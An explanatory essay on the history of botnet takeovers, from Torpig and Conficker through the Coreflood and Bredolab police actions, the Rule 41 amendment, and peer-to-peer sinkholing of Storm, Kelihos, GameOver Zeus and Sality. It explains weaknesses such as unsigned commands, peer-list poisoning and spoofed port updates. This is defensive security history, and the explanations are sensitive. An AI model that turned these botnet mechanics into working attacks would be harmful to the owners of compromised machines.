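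The team did not ask its university's ethics board for approval beforehand because it did not plan to study human subjects, but it obtained approval after realizing that it was collecting personal information. According to Stone-Gross and colleagues, a lawyer thought the collection might not count as a wiretap, since the bots had addressed the data to the team's server and nobody had intercepted it on its way elsewhere. The lawyer also considered the team's intention to help the victims. This was one lawyer's opinion of American law, and a team that collected the same data for another purpose could not have relied on it. The team encrypted the data, deleted it from the hosting companies' servers and eventually put the only drive holding it in a safe.

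### Why address counts mislead

Researchers often estimate a botnet's size by counting the internet addresses that contact a sinkhole. Torpig gave them a rare chance to test this method because each bot also sent an identifier, which it normally computed from its hard disk's model and serial number.

The team recorded 180,835 different identifiers between January 25 and February 4. This slightly undercounted the machines, because 2,079 of the identifiers arrived with conflicting details, such as two different versions of Windows, and so must have belonged to more than one machine. Counting distinct combinations of the identifier and four other fields gave 182,914 machines. The team then subtracted 114 that probably belonged to researchers or other curious people, which left 182,800. Of those 114, 40 had the identifier of a standard virtual machine, a simulated computer that researchers use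 to study malware safely, and 74 had sent requests that no real bot would send.

In the same ten days, 1,247,642 IP addresses contacted the server, an average of 6.83 for every infected machine. Many internet providers assign a customer an address for a limited time and then replace it, so one machine can appear in the logs as several, and one bot used 694 addresses.

Counting addresses can also understate a botnet's size, because machines in the same home or office often share one. The team found 9,336 bots behind 2,753 addresses, so counting addresses would have missed more than two-thirds of them. Across the whole botnet, however, changing addresses inflated the count by much more than sharing reduced it.

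The size of the error also varies by country. Germany had 325,816 addresses but 24,413 infected machines, a ratio of more than 13 to 1. The United States had 158,209 addresses and 54,627 machines, a ratio of less than 3 to 1. A map based on addresses would show twice as many infections in Germany as in the United States, although Germany had fewer than half as many.

Address counts are much more accurate over short periods. Few machines change their address within a single hour, so the hourly number of addresses was on average only 1.3% higher than the number of bots. Hourly counts measure the live population, the bots online at the same time, which for Torpig had a median of 49,272. This number is more useful for estimating how much traffic a botnet could send at one moment, while the total of 182,800 is a better guide to how many owners need to be told. A number of addresses can't be used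 for either estimate unless the report also gives the period it covers.

### Conficker's signed updates

Conficker, which appeared in November 2008, spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had patched the month before. Like Torpig, it computed domain names from the date. The first version, Conficker A, generated 250 names a day across five top-level domains, and Conficker B, released at the end of December, generated a different 250 across eight. Each bot got the date from a popular website, such as Google or Yahoo, because the infected computer's clock might be wrong.

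The bots checked these domains for a program to download and run. *An Analysis of Conficker's Logic and Rendezvous Points* (Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran, 2009) found that the bots discarded any file without the operator's valid digital signature. An outsider who registered one of the domains would therefore receive visits from the bots but could not make them run anything.

Leder and Werner (2009), in *Know Your Enemy*, looked for a way around the check and judged forgery practically infeasible. Conficker A used a 1,024-bit key and later versions a 4,096-bit one. They removed a section on flaws in Conficker that outsiders could exploit from the public version of the paper, at the request of the group coordinating the response. Publishing the flaws would have helped criminals as well as defenders.

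### From buying names to blocking them

Early in the outbreak, the security company Support Intelligence paid for the names itself. Piscitello (2010), in *Conficker Summary and Review*, reports that the company was registering 500 a day through a single registrar and pointing them at sinkholes. At $5 to $10 a name, this would have cost $2,500 to $5,000 a day. The effort might have ended like the security firm FireEye's recent one against the spam botnet Srizbi. In late 2008, FireEye kept Srizbi from its operators for about two weeks by registering domain names, until it could no longer afford them and the operators took the botnet back.

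On January 28, 2009, Support Intelligence asked ICANN for help with the cost. Researchers, registry companies and ICANN's managers met in Atlanta on February 3, where the three companies that ran .com, .net, .org, .info and .biz agreed to block the names. ICANN waived its usual registration fees, and China's registry soon agreed to block the .cn names. From then on, researchers computed each day's list in advance and sent it to the registries, which blocked the operator from registering them. Many of the names led to sinkholes. The participants later called themselves the Conficker Working Group. When they announced their cooperation on February 12, they already held every Conficker name for the next ten days.

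The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a history commissioned by the U.S. Department of Homeland Security, describes the daily work that remained. Some of the generated names already had owners, and a member of the group had to find out whether each was a business, a researcher or a criminal. One name belonged to Southwest Airlines, and millions of bots were due to contact it on March 13. The airline redirected it to one of the group's sinkholes before the bots arrived. The group mistakenly shut down a few legitimate websites and restored them when the owners complained.

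The operator responded quickly. On February 16, researchers received a variant of Conficker B that could accept signed updates without using a domain name. A bigger change followed in Conficker C, which some companies call Conficker D. Microsoft's *The Story of Conficker, part 3* (2009) dates its discovery to March 4. From April 1, Conficker C would generate 50,000 domain names a day across 110 endings, most of which belonged to individual countries.

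To register all of these names, the group would have had to buy 50,000 × 365 = 18.25 million a year, at a cost of about $91 million at $5 each or about $183 million at $10. The bots would try each name on only one day, but registrars sell names by the year. The table compares this with the earlier designs, using the same price range for every ending.

| Malware | Names generated | Names in a year | Cost of registering all of them |
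|---|---|---|---|
| Torpig | 3 a week and 3 a day | About 1,250 | $6,300 to $12,500 |
| Conficker A and B | 500 a day | 182,500 | $0.9 million to $1.8 million |
| Conficker C | 50,000 a day | 18.25 million | $91 million to $183 million |

Having registries block the names avoided most of this cost, because a registry can reserve a name without anyone paying for it. The registry company Afilias said in *Conficker*, an Internet News report, that it had already blocked more than 300,000 names and expected the total to pass a million within the year.

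Blocking the names required cooperation from more than 100 organizations, and ICANN had less than a month to contact them. Most registries agreed to help, but some country registries refused to block names without a court order, a few told ICANN that their national rules did not allow it, and one took the request as a threat. Piscitello points out that a delay of even one day can defeat the purpose when the list of names changes daily. He concluded that blocking does not scale, because each increase in names and domain endings involves more organizations and creates more chances for a mistake.

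### Counting bots without commanding them

Each Conficker C bot tried only 500 of the 50,000 names each day, chosen at random, so a single name would attract about 1% of the bots. Symantec's *W32.Downadup.C Pseudo-Random Domain Name Generation* (2009), which calls Conficker "Downadup", estimated that an operator who registered one name a day could reach a third of the botnet within a month. If each bot makes a fresh choice every day, the figure is closer to a quarter, since 1 − 0.99^30 is about 0.26. Either way, the operator could wait, while the group had to block 50,000 names every day.

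The same arithmetic made counting the bots much easier than isolating them. A bot that tries 1% of the names has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of missing all of a given 300. About 95% of the bots online would therefore contact a sinkhole that held only 300 of the day's 50,000 names. To cut those bots off from the operator, the group had to block the other 49,700 as well.

Counting connections still did not give the number of infected machines, because Conficker's bots, unlike Torpig's, did not send a unique identifier. Porras and colleagues recorded 4.7 million addresses for Conficker A and 6.7 million for Conficker B during their study. They estimated that fewer than 1 million machines were active for A and fewer than 3 million for B, mainly from the number of addresses that made contact within a few days.

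Porras and colleagues also criticized the security firm F-Secure's method, which was to add up each bot's report of how many other machines it had infected. When they did the same for Conficker's seven most affected countries, they got more than 27 million infections. They suspected that this total included some machines several times, because Conficker could reinfect a machine. Torpig's ratio of 6.83 addresses per machine can't be used to correct such figures, because it depends on the period, the country and the number of machines that share an address.

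The group blocked nearly all the domain names for Conficker A and B, but some machines still upgraded to Conficker C on March 5. On March 10 and 17 the group failed to register two names because of human error, and more machines upgraded. The Rendon Group estimated that nearly a million machines moved to Conficker C in all. The operator had the private key, so one overlooked name was enough to deliver an update that the bots would accept.

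On April 1, the day Conficker C began to use its longer list of domain names, no update arrived. The Rendon Group writes that the Conficker Working Group had blocked all of that day's names, although this is hard to reconcile with the Rendon Group's own statement that a few registries had said their rules did not allow it. A week later the operator sent an update without using domain names, so blocking them could not stop it. Conficker C's bots could also find one another by scanning the internet and then pass new code directly between themselves, as Porras, Saidi and Yegneswaran (2009) describe in *Conficker C P2P Protocol and Implementation*. The update installed a program that sent spam and another that tried to sell victims fake antivirus software, and deleted itself on May 3.

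Nearly all of the 15 group members the Rendon Group interviewed thought they had succeeded in keeping the operator from controlling the botnet. The evidence supports them for Conficker A and B, which received no known updates after March 2009. It is less clear how much of this was due to the blocking. The Rendon Group says the operator did not seem to have tried very hard and may have been put off by the attention.

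The members thought their biggest failure was not cleaning the infected machines. Millions of bots contacted their sinkhole every day, but without the private key they could not use it to send a removal tool. They could only pass on the addresses and hope that internet providers and owners would act. In October 2009 the Shadowserver Foundation estimated that about seven million systems still had Conficker. By then some country registries had grown tired of the work and stopped blocking Conficker C's domain names, but the registries that mattered for Conficker A and B continued.

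## From listening to sending commands, 2008 to 2016

In April 2008, nine months before the Santa Barbara team took over Torpig, two researchers at the security company TippingPoint captured part of Kraken, a botnet that sent spam. Like the Santa Barbara team, they could have sent commands to the infected machines. They wanted to clean the machines, but a director at their company publicly disagreed. Police forces soon faced the same decision. In 2010 the Dutch police used a captured botnet to show victims a warning, and in 2011 the FBI used one to switch the malware off and, where owners agreed, to remove it.

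### The Kraken dispute

Kraken's bots looked for their server under names they generated at dynamic DNS services, which let customers keep one name while their internet address changes. Cody Pierce and Pedram Amini worked out the list of names and the encryption, registered some of the names, and ran a server that imitated the operator's. Naraine (2008) reports in *Kraken Botnet Infiltration Triggers Ethics Debate* that the server received more than 1.8 million requests in seven days, mostly from home broadband users. Nobody knew exactly how many machines sent them. Microsoft's *Oderoor* cites one estimate of 185,000 bots sending 9 billion emails a day, and another of 400,000 from the security company Damballa.

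Amini said the researchers could use the update function in Kraken's protocol to send an "update" that removed the malware. They could also tell a bot to kill the process that handled its communication, after which neither they nor the operator would hear from it again. Pierce said this would have taken one more click, but the researchers sent neither command.

Pierce and Amini thought cleaning machines this way would help slow the spread of botnets. Pierce compared an infected computer to a wild driver who endangers everyone else on the street. By one estimate, Kraken had 185,000 bots. If they sent 9 billion emails a day, each sent about 49,000, so a home PC that stayed infected for another week sent about 340,000 more. With 400,000 bots, another estimate, the weekly figure would be about 160,000.

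David Endler, TippingPoint's director of security research, answered that whoever sends the command doesn't know what the machine is for, and that it might be running someone's life support. He also cited the company's legal liability as a main reason for leaving the machines alone. Andrew Hay of Q1 Labs, another security company, objected to sending any command without the owner's knowledge and approval, even one that removed malware.

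Careful testing would weaken Endler's objection, which is about risk, but no amount of testing would satisfy Hay. Leaving the infection in place was also risky, because criminals could already change the Kraken program on an infected hospital computer whenever they liked, and they had less reason than TippingPoint to test their updates. But a crash caused by TippingPoint would have had an identifiable victim who could sue the company, while the spam was spread over millions of recipients who would never have blamed the researchers. This difference explains why the company held back, but it doesn't show that holding back did less harm.

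### Bredolab's warning page

On October 25, 2010, the Dutch police announced that they had taken down Bredolab, a botnet criminals used to install other malware on victims' PCs. Their High Tech Crime Team had seized 143 command servers with help from a Dutch hosting provider, the security company Fox-IT and others (Martin, *Anti-botnet operations*, 2010). The police then used the botnet to upload their own program to the infected computers. The program sent the victim's browser to a police website, which explained that the computer had Bredolab. iTnews' *Botnet sending Bredolab trojan dismantled, one arrested* reports that more than 100,000 computers received the warning within about two days.

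A warning left the malware in place and let the owner decide what to do about it. It also let the police reach victims without first asking an internet provider to identify them, a step that had caused trouble for the Torpig and Conficker teams. But owners could not easily tell the police page from the fake virus warnings that criminals were showing people at the time.

The Dutch police had run code on strangers' computers, many of them outside the Netherlands. The security company F-Secure noted that this is rare because it might count as unauthorized use, even with good intentions. Dissent (2010), in *Did Dutch Police Break the Law Taking Down a Botnet?*, reported the journalist Jeremy Kirk's view that doing so probably broke computer crime laws.

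The takedown was also incomplete. Martin reports that a couple of command nodes were still active, and the Internet Governance Project's *Dutch police inflates Bredolab botnet success by factor of ten* (2010) says the botnet was working again within days. Atif Mushtaq of FireEye, quoted in Microsoft's *Bredolab botnet infiltrated*, offered a different explanation, which was that the surviving variant may have come from leaked code somebody else was using. In that case the police may have captured one operator's botnet and left another's untouched. The same page gives an estimate of up to 29 million infected computers. Even if the true number was a tenth of that, the first 100,000 warnings reached only about 3% of them.

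### Coreflood's stop command

Six months later, American authorities went further than the Dutch police had, but they asked a court first. The Coreflood botnet had been recording keystrokes and stealing from bank accounts for nearly a decade and had infected more than two million computers. On April 12, 2011, the government seized five of its command servers and 29 domain names. The U.S. Attorney's Office in Connecticut also sued 13 unnamed defendants for wire fraud, bank fraud and illegal interception of communications.

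The seizures isolated the bots but did not stop them. The Department of Justice explained that a Coreflood bot kept running and collecting the victim's data even when its server did not reply. The government therefore asked for a temporary restraining order, an emergency order that a court can issue before the defendants are heard. The order allowed the government to set up substitute servers and answer infected computers in the United States with a command that stopped the malware.

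This worked because Coreflood was old. Virus Bulletin's *Department of Justice shuts down Coreflood botnet* (2011) points out that it lacked the authentication found in many newer botnets, so its bots obeyed any server that sent the right command. According to Cowperthwait (2011) in *Cyber Law Tracker*, the nonprofit Internet Systems Consortium was to operate the substitute server under law enforcement supervision.

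The stop command lasted only until the computer restarted. Coreflood tried to run every time the machine was switched on. It then sent its usual request for commands, known as a beacon, and the substitute server replied with another stop command. If the FBI had switched off the server, every machine still infected would have resumed recording keystrokes at its next restart.

The government could have commanded the bots to delete themselves, but Don Jackson of Dell SecureWorks says in Dark Reading's *Coreflood botnet an attractive target for takedown for many reasons* that it chose not to because deletion might crash the computers. iTnews' *Coreflood takedown may lead to trouble* reports that Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, thought even the stop command was "very dangerous". Owners of infected computers could opt out of the order if they wanted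 to keep Coreflood running.

The FBI also limited what it collected. Its servers, unlike the Santa Barbara team's, did not store the content that the bots sent. As a result, the FBI could not tell one infected computer from another and never knew how many it was commanding.

### How much the stop command achieved

The FBI measured the Coreflood botnet by counting beacons from infected computers. Beacons from American computers fell from about 800,000 on April 13 to fewer than 100,000 on April 22, according to eWeek's *FBI Claims Victory in Neutralizing Coreflood, But Needs Time for Total Fix* (2011). The U.S. government told the court in its *Government's Supplemental Memorandum in Support of Preliminary Injunction* (2011) that the botnet had shrunk by nearly 90% in the United States and more than 75% overseas.

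These percentages are rough because a computer that restarted three times in a day sent at least three beacons, while one that stayed off sent none. Many office computers would also have been off on April 22, which was Good Friday. Foreign bots sent beacons more often because they received no command to stop, so the government compared each group only with its own level on April 13.

Judging by the overseas figure, the stop command probably did not cause most of the decline, because foreign computers never received it. The seizures helped both foreign and American computers by preventing Coreflood's operators from releasing the regular updates that had kept it ahead of antivirus software, which let antivirus companies catch up. The government suggested that infections fell faster in the United States because of the stop command and the FBI's notices to victims, but said it did not know for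 certain.

The stop command's clearest benefit was that victims lost no more data while they cleaned their machines. The FBI matched some of the addresses to about 20 hospitals and health care companies, 17 state or local government agencies, three airports and hundreds of businesses. One hospital network found Coreflood on about 2,000 of its 14,000 computers. Its security chief reported that, because the malware had stopped, staff could focus on repairs instead of rushing to stop data loss. This was a single case, which the government chose for its own court filing, but it involved the kind of victim Endler had worried about.

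### Removal with written consent

The court extended the order with a preliminary injunction. The FBI then began using Coreflood's own uninstall function to remove it from the computers of organizations that agreed in writing. An FBI agent stated under oath in the *Declaration of Briana Neumiller* (2011) that the bureau had tested the function successfully on infected test computers, and that it undid some of Coreflood's changes to Windows without affecting the user's files. The government told the court about the plan but did not ask for permission, because it considered the owners' consent sufficient.

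KrebsOnSecurity (2011) reported that by June the FBI had sent about 19,000 uninstall commands to computers belonging to 24 organizations. All 24 had consented, and none reported any harm. The average was nearly 800 commands per organization, so this approach suited large victims with an IT department that could sign a consent form. The FBI could not do the same for home users, because it could reach most of them only through their internet providers.

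The FBI then asked to switch off the substitute server because the number of infected machines had stopped falling and agents had to watch the server closely to make sure it worked properly. Coreflood would start running again on the remaining computers, and the government would no longer command them. But as long as the government held the domain names, Coreflood's operators could not reach those computers or collect the data.

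### What one judge can authorize under Rule 41

The Coreflood order came from a civil suit. Prosecutors used similar orders to set up substitute servers for the GameOver Zeus and Dridex botnets, as the Department of Justice noted in a later court filing. In a criminal investigation, agents generally need a warrant to search infected computers. Rule 41 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure allowed a judge to issue one only for property in the judge's own district, with a few exceptions. The United States has 94 federal districts, and the Department of Justice argued in *Ensuring Botnets Are Not "Too Big to Investigate"* that searching a nationwide botnet could require identical applications in each of them at the same time.

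An amendment that took effect on December 1, 2016, removed this obstacle. Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B), one magistrate judge can authorize agents to search computers remotely, and to seize or copy data on them, inside and outside the judge's district. Three conditions apply:

- The investigation concerns a crime under the part of the federal computer fraud law that covers damage to computers.
- The computers have been "damaged without authorization". Installing malware is enough, because the law counts any impairment of a system's integrity as damage.
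- The computers are in five or more districts, and activities related to the crime may have occurred in the judge's own district.

A companion provision, Rule 41(b)(6)(A), covers computers whose location someone has hidden by technical means.

The text has no provision for deleting malware, so the government has to treat deletion as a kind of seizure. The FBI explained this reasoning in an affidavit for a later warrant against the KV Botnet, a network of hacked routers, which the Department of Justice published. Hackers had used the routers to commit crimes, so the government could seize them as instruments of those crimes. Deleting the malware was a less intrusive way to seize the routers than taking them from their owners.

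The Congressional Research Service's *Disrupting Botnets* (2024) explains that agents generally have 14 days to carry out such a warrant. That is long enough to send a removal command, but repeating a stop command for about two months, as the server did with Coreflood, would require further warrants. Agents must also make "reasonable efforts" to give the computer's owner a copy of the warrant and a receipt, by email or other electronic means if necessary. In practice, the FBI posts a notice on its website and asks internet providers to tell their customers. A judge can delay the notice, normally for up to 30 days, if telling owners immediately might alert the botnet's operators.

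One of the first botnet warrants under the new rule was a modest one against Kelihos in April 2017. It allowed the FBI to redirect infected computers to a substitute server and record their addresses, according to the government's description quoted in Techdirt's *FBI Tries New Rule 41 Changes On For Size* (2017). Prosecutors later obtained warrants for the much larger operations against Emotet and Qakbot.

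### Objections to the rule and the government's answers

The Department of Justice mainly defended the amendment by arguing that it only settled which court could hear a warrant application. The government would still have to show probable cause, and the Fourth Amendment would still require the warrant to describe the places to be searched. In *The Rule 41 Amendments*, the American Civil Liberties Union called the change substantive and said it needed an act of Congress. One warrant could now cover millions of computers, most of them belonging to victims.

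The department was right about the text, but if 94 simultaneous applications were impossible in practice, as it argued, then the old rule had prevented some operations that the new one would allow. Orin Kerr, a law professor who helped draft the amendment and voted for it, told the Associated Press (2016) that Congress should hold hearings on what the government ought to do when it knows about thousands of hijacked computers. Senators opposed to the amendment tried to block or delay it, but Congress let it take effect without deciding that question.

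EFF objected that the government could now hack people whom criminals had already hacked, and that its code might damage their devices or open them to further attacks. In *Additional Considerations Regarding the Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules*, the department replied that the law already lets police search an innocent victim's property, and that it would be strange to forbid them from searching a crime scene. It accepted that every operation carries some risk, but said that investigators test their tools beforehand and that the risk has to be weighed against the harm criminals are already doing.

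That is close to Pierce and Amini's argument, and the Coreflood removals support it. But the rule doesn't require testing, which is the department's own practice. The ACLU pointed out that an application need not explain how the remote search will work or how it could affect third parties. Judges also hear these applications with only the government's lawyers present, and the Congressional Research Service's *Digital Searches and Seizures* records the concern that judges may lack the technical knowledge to question what they are told. The department said defendants could challenge a warrant later if prosecutors used the evidence at trial. That is little help to someone whose computer crashes during a cleanup, because that person is not on trial.

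Critics also expected prosecutors to choose sympathetic judges. Crimes involving a large botnet may touch almost every district, so the rule gives prosecutors a wide choice of where to apply. EFF cited Stephen Smith, a Texas magistrate judge known for examining such requests closely. Smith said he had received no applications during his last two days of criminal duty, while the next judge received an "extra helping".

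### Computers in other countries

A US warrant does not make it legal to change a computer in another country. Caldwell, in *Rule 41 Changes Ensure a Judge May Consider Warrants*, wrote for the Department of Justice that the Rule 41 amendment authorized no search, inside or outside the United States, that existing law did not already permit. EFF was more worried about computers whose location is hidden, because agents may not know until afterward that they have searched a machine abroad. Botnet operations can partly avoid this problem by sorting bots by internet address. The FBI sent Coreflood's stop command only to American addresses and passed the foreign ones to the authorities in the countries concerned. The KV Botnet warrant also covered only routers in the United States.

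Dutch police acted on Bredolab without a law written for the purpose, but the Netherlands later passed one. Since March 2019, Article 126nba of the Dutch Code of Criminal Procedure has allowed a prosecutor, with an investigating judge's authorization, to order police to break into a computer remotely when investigating serious crimes. The permitted purposes include making data inaccessible, which can cover disabling malware. The Dutch parliament debated this power before enacting it, whereas American prosecutors have to justify the same act under a rule about searches and seizures. A Dutch order still cannot bind another country, and most of the computers in a large botnet are usually abroad.

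## Capturing networks that have no central server, 2007 to 2026

Coreflood's operators controlled it through a few servers and domain names, so the U.S. government could seize the whole control channel in a day. Peer-to-peer botnets have no such channel, which is why some operators adopted the design. But without a central server, nobody checks who joins the network, and every bot needs working addresses for other bots. Outsiders have used both weaknesses to capture peer-to-peer botnets, from Storm in 2008 to Sality in August 2026.

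### Joining Storm

The Storm botnet appeared in January 2007 and sent spam, stole passwords and flooded websites with traffic. Nobody knew its size, though ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, mentioned suspicions that it had more than a million bots. The bots found their orders through Overnet, a file-sharing network. In Storm's first version, the bots shared this network with people who were only exchanging files.

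Overnet was a distributed hash table, a database that many computers store jointly. Each computer had a numeric ID, each entry had a numeric key, and the computers with IDs closest to an entry's key stored that entry. A Storm bot calculated the current keys from the time and looked them up to find the encoded address of a command server, which it then contacted for orders. The keys served the same purpose as Torpig's domain names, but nobody had to buy them.

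An outsider who extracted the calculation from one copy of the malware could predict which keys the bots would look up next. As Rossow and colleagues recount, Thorsten Holz and other researchers showed in 2008 how to add computers to the network with IDs close to those keys. The bots' searches then ended at the researchers' computers instead of leading to the command servers. Researchers call this an eclipse attack because false members of the network hide the real ones.

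Storm's bots did not check who had written an order either. In December 2008, at a conference in Berlin, another group demonstrated that anybody could send the bots a program and make them run it. An outsider could therefore both isolate the bots and command them without help from a registrar or a hosting company. Nugache, a peer-to-peer botnet a year older than Storm, already signed its orders with a 4,096-bit key. By signing orders, Storm's author could have prevented outsiders from commanding the bots, but not from isolating them.

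### The 2013 resilience study

Rossow and colleagues tested whether later networks were harder to capture. They treated each botnet as a graph, with each bot as a point and each entry on its peer list as an arrow to another bot. A sinkholing attack succeeds when every live bot has an arrow to at least one sinkhole and no arrow to any other machine that accepts connections. The team measured 11 active botnets in November 2012 and tried prototype attacks on live botnets.

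The team counted the bots using crawlers and sensors. A crawler requests peer lists from one bot after another. A sensor is a fake bot that gets onto peer lists and waits for other bots to contact it. The team placed its sensors three weeks in advance so that many bots would list them, then compared the two methods over 24 hours.

For Sality's two networks, the crawler found 24,464 internet addresses and the sensor found 1,007,899. Sality's bots shared only the addresses of peers that accepted connections, and only one at a time, so a crawler never learned of most infected machines. ZeroAccess bots passed on any address they had, and the gap was much smaller, with about 1.15 million addresses found by the crawler and 1.40 million by the sensor. A takeover of Sality planned from crawler data alone would have missed nearly 98% of the addresses.

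These figures count IP addresses, which can overstate the number of machines, as they did for Torpig. GameOver Zeus, a peer-to-peer version of the Zeus banking malware, gave each bot an ID. In one day, a sensor on its network recorded 193,495 addresses but only about 140,000 IDs.

The team then examined how an outsider could add a sinkhole to the bots' peer lists and remove the real peers. The table compares the four families that were still active.

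| Botnet | Bots contact their peers every | Entries a sinkhole can replace | Entries an outsider can spoil per message | Backup channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kelihos | 10 minutes | Less recent ones | All | A domain name with changing addresses |
| ZeroAccess v2 | 256 seconds | Less recent ones | 16 | None |
| GameOver Zeus | 30 minutes | Any | 10 | 1,000 generated domain names a week |
| Sality | 40 minutes | Those with a low score | 1 per internet address | None |

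Kelihos was relatively easy to capture, and Rossow and colleagues expected a sustained attack on ZeroAccess to succeed too. An attack on GameOver Zeus would work only temporarily unless domain registries also blocked its backup domains. They called Sality "extremely resilient to sinkholing" because its bots scored their peers and did not replace those with good scores with new ones.

The team got its sinkholes onto the peer lists of many Sality bots by having them follow the protocol strictly until they earned good scores. Removing the real peers was harder, and the team found only one way to do it. When a Sality bot received an announcement from a peer already on its list, it updated that peer's port number. A sender could fake its address, so a false announcement could give a real peer the wrong port and make the entry useless.

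*Sality* (Falliere, 2011), an analysis for Symantec, had described the same port update as a protection because it kept one machine from filling a list with many entries for itself. However, the false announcements could not reach bots behind firewalls or home routers. Fewer than 1% of the addresses that contacted the sensor belonged to bots that had answered the crawler, so the attack left most of the botnet unaffected.

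### Kelihos and peer-list poisoning

In peer-list poisoning, an outsider sends bots false entries until their peer lists contain only addresses the outsider has chosen. Kelihos, a spam botnet that appeared in late 2010, is a simple example. When a Kelihos bot received a peer list from another bot, it merged the list with its own and preferred the most recent entries. An outsider could therefore replace all of a bot's entries by sending a full list of false ones that looked recent. The bot then passed the false entries on to other bots, including bots behind firewalls, which the outsider could not contact directly.

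Tillmann Werner, who helped write the 2013 study, captured a version of Kelihos live on stage. According to MajorGeeks' *Kelihos botnet taken down live on stage*, he joined the network with a PC that used the bots' own protocol and sent out a list of 500 addresses, the most a bot could store. All 500 led to his sinkhole.

Kelihos had a backup domain name, but a bot used it only if none of its peers replied. The sinkhole therefore had to keep answering in the right format, or the bots would have gone to the domain name and could have found the operator again.

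Microsoft and Kaspersky carried out the first takeover of Kelihos in September 2011, against a version with an estimated 40,000 bots. Microsoft also added Kelihos to the removal tool it distributes to Windows users, which could clean machines without a signed order. *Waledac Kelihos Botnet Takeover, Detection and Protection* (Stone-Gross, 2012) describes the second takeover, on March 21, 2012. False entries completely replaced the bots' peer lists, and more than 118,000 bots contacted the sinkhole within a week. On average, 13,855 were online at a time.

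Within hours of that takeover, somebody had launched a new version that appeared to spread through Facebook, Krebs on Security reported. The researchers still held the old bots, but the operator had kept the source code and could infect other machines. Stone-Gross found that criminals who install malware for a fee were distributing Kelihos, so the operator could also pay for new infections.

The fifth generation of Kelihos ran from the summer of 2013 until April 2017, when police arrested its operator, Pyotr Levashov, who had rebuilt the botnet after earlier takedowns. The security company CrowdStrike helped the FBI poison the botnet's peer lists, and its *Inside the Takedown of ZOMBIE SPIDER and the Kelihos Botnet* reports 50,541 infections at the sinkhole. The company had estimated the botnet's size at 50,000 to 75,000, so the operation reached most of it.

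CrowdStrike says Levashov was also behind Storm and Waledac, the spam botnet that came between Storm and Kelihos. Storm and Waledac used unsigned commands, but Kelihos used signed ones from its first version, so outsiders could no longer issue their own. Its peer lists remained open to outsiders from 2011 to 2017, even though Levashov had seen researchers use peer lists against him.

Rossow and colleagues explain that this weakness is harder to fix because vouching for every bot would require a central authority to approve new members, which a peer-to-peer design is meant to do without. An operator can sign every order because one person writes them all.

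### GameOver Zeus and its backup domains

GameOver Zeus stole banking passwords and installed other criminals' malware. Its bots accepted a different kind of false entry in their peer lists. When a bot received a request from an ID already on its list, it updated the address stored with that ID. In their prototype attack, Rossow and colleagues sent requests using the IDs of real peers, so the bots replaced those peers' addresses with the sinkhole's. Bots behind firewalls received up to ten false entries each time they asked the sinkhole for new peers. The researchers had to limit how fast they sent requests because the bots blocked any address that sent too many.

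GameOver's backup channel was harder to deal with than Kelihos's. A bot turned to this channel after seven days without updating itself or its configuration, even if its peers were still answering. A sinkhole could reply to every routine check, but it could not supply an update because updates needed the operator's signature. Every successfully poisoned bot therefore turned to its backup channel within a week. The bot first tried some fixed internet addresses and then a random selection from that week's 1,000 domain names. If the operator had registered a name the bot tried, the bot would download a new peer list and rejoin his network.

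This made it risky to deal with the peer network first and the domain names later. The defenders could expect at most seven days before bots tried the backup channel, and a bot last updated six days before the poisoning would try it the next day.

Blocking the domain names first would have been no safer, because the operator would have noticed and could have used the working peer network to send an update with a different domain algorithm. Torpig's operators had escaped in a similar way in 2009, through a channel that the Santa Barbara team did not control.

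The operation that began on May 30, 2014, therefore targeted the peer-to-peer network and the backup domains at the same time. According to CrowdStrike's *GameOver* (2014), the defenders spread a peer list that kept the operator from introducing new peers, and redirected the backup domains to sinkholes. They also took the operator's own servers offline so that he could not react during the first few hours, while the false list was still spreading. The botnet generated 1,000 backup names a week, or 52,000 a year, across six endings, including .ru. Conficker C generated 18.25 million a year across 110 endings.

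CrowdStrike estimated the number of captured machines at more than two million and called this a lower bound. That estimate is about 14 times the number of bot IDs that Rossow and colleagues recorded in one day in November 2012. CrowdStrike acknowledged that other researchers' monitoring tools were filling the network with false data. It tried to correct for this by counting several IDs at one address as a single machine, but the true number may still have been lower.

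The operation also stopped Cryptolocker, malware that GameOver Zeus installed on some computers. Cryptolocker encrypted the victim's files and demanded a ransom, but it first had to get an encryption key from its server, which it found through generated domain names. The defenders redirected those names, which cut newly infected machines off from the server. Without a key, the malware could not encrypt files, so the defenders did not need to send it any commands.

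### How Sality's bots chose their peers

Sality was the oldest of the four families that the 2013 study found active, about six years older than the next, ZeroAccess. It began in 2003 as a virus that attached itself to program files and spread when people copied them. Early versions downloaded other malware from fixed web addresses. Defenders could easily block those addresses, so around 2008 the author added a peer-to-peer network to distribute new addresses.

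The network had one purpose, which was to deliver further malware. The operator released a "URL pack", a signed list of web addresses, and the bots passed it along and downloaded the files. Machines that accepted incoming connections served as super peers, the backbone of the network, which the other bots contacted for new packs. Falliere describes how a bot checked its peers every 40 minutes:

1. The bot sends each peer the number of its latest URL pack. If the peer has a newer pack, it sends it back. If the peer's pack is older, the bot sends its own.
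2. A correct reply adds one point to the peer's score. A missing or malformed reply subtracts one.
3. If the bot has fewer than 980 peers, it may request another one. The peer replies with a single address, picked at random from those on its list that have a positive score.
4. The bot deletes peers whose score has fallen to −30, as long as its list has at least 500 entries.

Each bot keeps its own scores for its peers and never shares them, so an outsider can't lower a peer's score by sending other bots bad reports about it. Forging messages from the peer doesn't work either, because only replies to the bot's own checks affect the score.

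The scores also keep peers on the list long after they go offline. A peer that has answered every check for one day has 36 points. If it then goes offline, it must miss 66 checks to reach −30, which takes 44 hours. A peer that has answered for 30 days has 1,080 points and would stay on the list for almost 31 days after going offline. A newcomer can take over an entry as soon as the entry's score is negative, but the score of a super peer that stays online never becomes negative, so an outsider trying to capture Sality had to make the entries for working peers stop working.

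### The takeover of August 31, 2026

CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) describes how the company took over the Sality botnet with the FBI and other authorities on August 31, 2026. It had to attack two separate networks, known as versions 3 and 4, which had the same operator but used different keys. Werner, now at CrowdStrike, told Reuters it was the company's most complex botnet takeover, according to The Record's *Sality, one of the longest-running botnets, finally gets disrupted*.

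Sality's bots accepted any machine that was publicly reachable and answered the protocol's greeting correctly, so CrowdStrike could add its own machines as full members. It started with the super peers, manipulating the checks between peers to invalidate the entries for real super peers. It then put sinkholes into the emptied lists. Once the super peers no longer had each other's addresses, new packs stopped spreading.

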